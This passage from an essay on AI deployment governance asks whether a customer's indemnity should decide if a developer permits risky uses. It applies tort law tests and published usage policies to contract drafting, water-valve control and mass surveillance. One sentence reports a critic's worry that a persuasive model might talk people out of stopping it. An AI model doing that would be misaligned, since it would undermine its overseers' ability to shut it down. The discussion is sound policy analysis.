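| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50 | 65 |
| 90% | 90 | 117 |
| 100% | 100 | 130 |

If the rival is equally careful, refusing never increases the harm, but it may hardly reduce it. If the rival is more dangerous, refusing increases the harm once the chance of replacement passes 77%. The last column should concern a developer that believes it is the most careful company in its industry, as Anthropic tends to, because that belief implies that any rival replacing it would be less careful.

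The numbers were probably less discouraging in Anthropic's case. In February it was the only AI company approved for the military's classified networks, and the Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude, so replacement wasn't instant. The refusal may also have affected what OpenAI, the replacement, agreed to. Axios reported that the Pentagon had refused to give Anthropic the protection it wanted for commercially purchased data. Days later, OpenAI's contract gained a clause covering such data. Anthropic's refusal had drawn attention to the issue, but OpenAI was also facing public criticism, so it would be too much to say that the refusal caused the change.

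Every supplier can also make the replaceability argument. If eight companies each reason that the other seven will sell, all eight sell, even though none wanted the use to go ahead and together they could have prevented it. On Kutz's view, replaceability isn't a complete excuse, because each crew that flew took part in bombing Dresden even though staying home wouldn't have saved the city. Williams, too, thought a theory that tells George to take the job without a second thought ignores something important, that the work would then be his.

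A developer that refuses a use only to avoid being involved does little for the people at risk if a worse system takes its place. It should at least ask how likely a replacement is and whether it could get better safeguards by staying. The customer's indemnity doesn't change either answer, because a rival's willingness to sell doesn't depend on who promised to pay Anthropic.

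## What should decide whether a use is permitted, if not who pays?

American courts regularly judge whether a product or activity is too dangerous without considering whether someone has promised to reimburse the defendant. Two of their tests are useful to a developer, although courts apply them after an accident and the developer has to decide beforehand.

### Two tests that ignore the payer

Under the risk-utility test, a court decides whether a product's design is defective by comparing it with a safer design the maker could have used. The court asks whether the reduction in risk was worth the added expense and any loss of usefulness. New Jersey Courts, in a note to the state's standard jury instructions, describe the alternative as "practical, feasible, and safer overall." An older test asks whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Clune (2024), in *The Contemporary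 Case for Consumer Expectations*, reports that about half of the states have dropped or restricted the older test in favor of risk-utility.

The older test wouldn't help much with the water utility's agent, because the residents never see the product and have no expectations about it. Under the risk-utility test, the agent without its safeguard is defective, since spending $5 million a year would prevent $10 million of expected loss. The utility's indemnity isn't part of the calculation. But courts mostly use the test to compare versions of a product, and seldom to decide whether anyone should sell the product at all.

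The second test comes closer to that question. Section 520 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American law that the American Law Institute published in 1977, lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous:

1. There is a high degree of risk of some harm to people or property.
2. The harm is likely to be great.
3. Reasonable care can't eliminate the risk.
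4. The activity is uncommon.
5. The activity is inappropriate to the place where it happens.
6. Its danger outweighs its value to the community.

A court that finds an activity abnormally dangerous imposes strict liability rather than banning the activity, so a developer applying the same factors to decide whether to permit a use has to adjust them.

The sixth factor, an activity's value, matters more for permission than for liability. *Robust Rationales, Slender Doctrines* (2009) notes that the Restatement (Third) no longer treats value as a direct factor. That makes sense for deciding who pays, because the people who carry on a valuable activity can pay for its accidents and continue. But a decision about whether to permit the activity has to count its value, because refusing permission gives that value up.

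The fourth factor, how common an activity is, should be dropped. Shavell (2024) calls it ill-advised because it exempts common activities however dangerous they are, including hunting, construction and the transmission of natural gas. If a hundred utilities let AI agents run their valves, the use would be common but no safer.

Much also depends on how the court describes the activity. In a case that Sykes discusses, a railroad sued the manufacturer Cyanamid over the cost of cleaning up spilled acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable liquid. The trial court relied heavily on the six factors and held that shipping the chemical in bulk through a residential part of Chicago was abnormally dangerous. An appeals court reversed in 1990, reasoning that ordinary care would have prevented the leak and that trains can't easily avoid cities. Similarly, a developer could reject a use described as "an AI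 agent runs the valves" but accept "an AI agent runs the valves while an engineer can stop it."

### What the developers' own rules weigh

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since November 12, bans some uses outright and attaches conditions to others. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes controls the company added for cases where Claude takes physical actions on its own. If a fault in plant equipment could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Claude, and a controller that doesn't depend on the model must enforce limits such as pressure. For advice and decisions in fields such as law and medicine, a qualified person must review the output and remains responsible for it, but accepting responsibility doesn't replace the review.

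Under its policy, Anthropic may relax its restrictions for some government customers if it judges that the contract's limits on use and the safeguards are adequate. A customer's promise about its conduct can therefore affect what Anthropic permits, but the policy doesn't mention promises to pay for harm.

Of these rules, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, comes closest to giving weight to a customer's assurance. OpenAI can grant exceptions case by case, based on factors such as the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's "compliance commitments." The list isn't exhaustive, so OpenAI could also consider an indemnity, but the policy doesn't mention one. For national security work, OpenAI has separate principles that rule out mass domestic surveillance regardless of the partner. It has also committed not to deploy powerful systems where no appropriate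 body can meaningfully oversee their use.

The companies' safety frameworks cover whole models, not individual customers. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, its thresholds currently cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) aims for the benefits of the company's models to exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large", which includes people who will never sue. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic assesses both overall risk and marginal risk, which is the danger its own model adds to what already exists. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must approve any decision to go ahead that rests partly on marginal risk. This is a sensible check on the argument that a rival would do the same thing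 anyway.

OpenAI tracks a dangerous capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz criticizes the last criterion in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepts that a harm people can deal with after it starts may not belong on the list, but thinks OpenAI was wrong to leave out persuasion, because a persuasive model might convince people not to stop it.

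Developers also give their models principles. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to consider how severe and reversible a harm would be, how many people it would affect and whether they consented. Companies that accept Anthropic's usage policies take on responsibility for using Claude appropriately, and a user who lies to get help takes on part of the blame. But some limits, such as the one on helping to make biological weapons, apply whatever reason the user gives. OpenAI (2026) similarly describes behavior standards meant to prevent its models from facilitating critical harms.

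Neither company's published usage rules permit anything on the basis of an indemnity. This is only moderate evidence of what happens in practice, because companies negotiate indemnities in private and a sales team may well take them into account.

### A procedure

The tests and the rules overlap enough to suggest an order of questions.

1. **How much harm should everyone expect, including the part nobody will pay for?** The developer compares this with the benefits and with the best safer alternative, as in the risk-utility test.
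2. **Can anyone undo the harm?** If not, the developer should ask for a larger margin of benefit, and should wait if research could soon settle the matter.
3. **Can the developer see how the customer uses the system, and withdraw it in time?**
4. **Have the people at risk consented, or has someone who answers to them agreed on their behalf?**
5. **Who pays, and can they?**

The question of who pays comes last because a good answer to it can't make up for a bad answer to the first four. If a use passes those but its victims would go unpaid, the developer can still refuse it or demand insurance.

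A developer couldn't do this for every customer, so it would work through the questions once for each kind of use, write the result into its usage policy, and revisit it when a customer asks for an exception. Uses that meet the earlier conditions for relying on a transfer, like the travel agency's chatbot, don't need the full procedure.

### Three uses with a full indemnity on offer

A legal software firm wants a model to draft 20,000 contracts a year for small businesses. If one draft in 100 contains a mistake costing $15,000, the expected harm is $3 million a year. Having a lawyer review every contract at $100 each would cost $2 million a year and catch 80% of the mistakes, preventing $2.4 million of that harm.

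Most of these mistakes cost only money, and the parties can often amend the contract. The developer can cut off a firm whose drafts keep going wrong, and the people who sign do so by choice. The developer should therefore permit the use and recommend the review. An indemnity from the firm works well here, because the firm can see the mistakes and afford to pay for them.

Anthropic's policy is stricter when the client is a private individual. A qualified person must review legal documents that a model prepares for an individual to sign, and the individual must know that AI was involved. An agreement between two companies appears to fall outside these requirements.

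**The utility's valves.** With an engineer approving large valve movements for $3 million a year, the $5 million safeguard was barely worth buying, but that calculation left out the people who would drown. Adding 500 deaths at $10 million each, as before, raises the cost of the disaster to $25 billion. With the engineer at work, the disaster has a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening each year. The safeguard would halve that chance, preventing $6.25 million of expected harm a year, so it is now clearly worth $5 million.

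With both precautions, the remaining expected harm is $6.25 million a year. A utility with $2 billion could pay only $500,000 of that, or 8%. The agent still saves $30 million, so the use looks worthwhile when everyone's gains and losses are counted together. But the deaths would be irreversible, so the developer should start with the small trial and rehearsed emergencies described earlier.

Withdrawing the agent while half the valves were open could be dangerous. Anthropic's requirement that equipment hold a safe state when the connection drops addresses this risk. If a simple, independent controller also prevents more than three valves from opening at once, a model error can no longer flood the whole town, which makes a disaster both smaller and less likely. OpenAI's policy requires human review of high-stakes automated actions in critical infrastructure, and having an engineer approve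 large valve movements would meet much of what both companies require.

The use should require public agreement from the city council or water regulator, after it has seen the risk estimates. If it refuses, the developer should refuse too, even if the utility manages to raise $20 billion.

Suppose an agency wants a model to analyze the location records, purchases and messages of 50 million people and flag possible terrorists. It obtained the data legally and offers the developer an unlimited indemnity. If 5,000 of the people are dangerous, and the model catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it would flag 4,500 dangerous people and about 500,000 harmless ones. More than 99% of the people flagged would be harmless.

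Some people would not learn why they had lost a job or could not travel. Many others would become careful about what they said. Hardly any could sue, so the unlimited indemnity would cost the agency very little. The agency could correct a file, but nobody could recall every copy or restore the conversations people avoided. If the system ran on a secret network, the developer might see none of this. Elected representatives might have approved the program, but monitoring can weaken the opposition that would hold them to account.

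The developer should refuse. Anthropic's policy bars tracking people without their consent, including by analyzing data that someone else has already collected. It allows aggregated or anonymized analysis if the purpose isn't prohibited, so a health agency could still look for an outbreak in anonymous clinic records from the same 50 million people.

| Question | Contract drafting | Valves | Monitoring a population |
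| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected yearly harm | $3 million, or $600,000 with review | $25 million, or $6.25 million with both precautions | About 500,000 people wrongly flagged, plus a loss nobody can price |
| Can anyone undo it? | Usually | Not the deaths | Mostly not |
| Can the developer watch and withdraw? | Yes | Yes, if the valves hold a safe state | Probably not |
| Consent or representation | The parties choose to sign | A council or regulator can decide | Doubtful |
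| Would the indemnity reach the victims? | Mostly | For about 8% of the harm | Hardly ever |
| Decision | Permit | Permit only with conditions | Refuse |

### Where there is no clear answer

The decision on the valves depends on an estimate that nobody can make precisely. After the utility pays $8 million for the two precautions, its remaining savings would justify using the agent only if the yearly chance of disaster were below about 1 in 1,140. The engineers estimated 1 in 4,000. If the true chance were four times higher, the agent would do more harm than good, and a few rehearsals couldn't reliably detect an error of that size.

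These figures treat the agent's risk as an addition, but the decision also depends on the risk without the agent. If the people who run the network today would cause the same disaster once in 2,000 years, using the agent with both precautions instead would halve the risk, so refusing would be the riskier choice.

The questions can also conflict. A security company may want a model that finds flaws in banks' software, which could prevent large thefts but also help a thief. Anthropic handles some of these requests through programs that verify customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Its online history of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes a 2024 plan to vet partners for trustworthiness and for how beneficial their use was. Vetting helps with the first question but not the second, because nobody can recall a dangerous method once it leaks. The developer still has to judge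 how much benefit would justify that risk.

Approval by elected representatives can leave out people who bear the risk. A council may accept a discount on its residents' water bills while a town downstream, which would also flood, has no vote. Legislative approval also makes surveillance rules less clear. OpenAI's definition of mass domestic surveillance centers on monitoring that is "unauthorized or unconstrained", so a program with a statute and some limits might fall outside it. The 500,000 innocent people would still count under the procedure, but a developer that refused would be putting its own judgment above that of elected lawmakers, which is harder to defend than refusing an agency acting on its own.

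### What a transfer still contributes

Transferring liability can help victims collect, especially through insurance or money set aside in advance. *Catastrophic Liability* says the nuclear liability scheme would get money to victims quickly but "does not limit the actual risk of harm."

Comparing an insurer's prices with and without a safeguard can also be informative. In the earlier example, cover for the valve disaster cost about $60 million a year, most of it for capital. If the insurer quoted $50 million with the safeguard installed, the $10 million difference would be its estimate of what the safeguard prevents. If it quoted the same price either way, it would be admitting that it couldn't tell how much the safeguard helps.

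Insurance can be a condition of access too. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) notes that cyber insurers charge companies less if they have good defenses and turn away those with weak ones, and that owners of commercial buildings have installed new roofs to get better rates. A developer could permit a risky use only for customers that carry a certain amount of cover from an insurer that has inspected the system. The inspector might notice things that the developer, which has never seen the pump rooms, would miss.

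An insurance requirement should supplement the first four questions, not replace them, because an insurer looks for losses it will have to pay. A small but careful utility might also be unable to afford the policy. Where the worst loss is modest, the developer could accept an engineer's report instead.

### Will developers use this discretion badly?

The strongest reason to prefer a simple rule about payment is distrust of the developers who would apply a complicated one. A developer might refuse uses that would embarrass it and permit more dangerous ones that are profitable. The published rules partly support this worry. Anthropic bans erotic chats and OpenAI bans real-money gambling, neither of which threatens bystanders as much as a badly run water network. Both companies also restrict the use of their models' output to train other models. OpenAI explains that such training could pass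 on abilities without the safeguards, which is a real concern, but the rule also protects OpenAI from competitors.

If permission depended on who pays, someone at the developer would still choose which indemnities to accept, and the choice would favor customers with the most money.

Better remedies would make a developer's discretion easier to check. OpenAI lets users appeal its enforcement decisions. Residents who think a permitted use endangers them have no such right, though they have more at stake than the utility does. OpenAI also plans to build precedents on national security work, which it compares to case law. It has promised to share them within the company but has not promised to publish them, whereas courts publish their decisions partly so that outsiders can criticize them. A developer could publish short reasons for its exceptions and leave out confidential details.

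A written procedure might also discourage honesty. Ramakrishnan argues that fear of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to investigate the risks of their models, since what they find could be used against them in court. An indemnity might help here, because a developer with less to lose in court would have less reason to avoid investigating. Ramakrishnan prefers a more direct solution, in which government bodies or credibly neutral experts ensure that developers investigate and reduce the risks. *Catastrophic Liability* uses Japanese nuclear governance before the Fukushima accident as an example of what can go wrong without real scrutiny, because it followed its formal procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge." A developer could likewise answer all five questions on a form and learn nothing from them, so an outside reviewer should be able to rerun the tests and reject the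 estimate.
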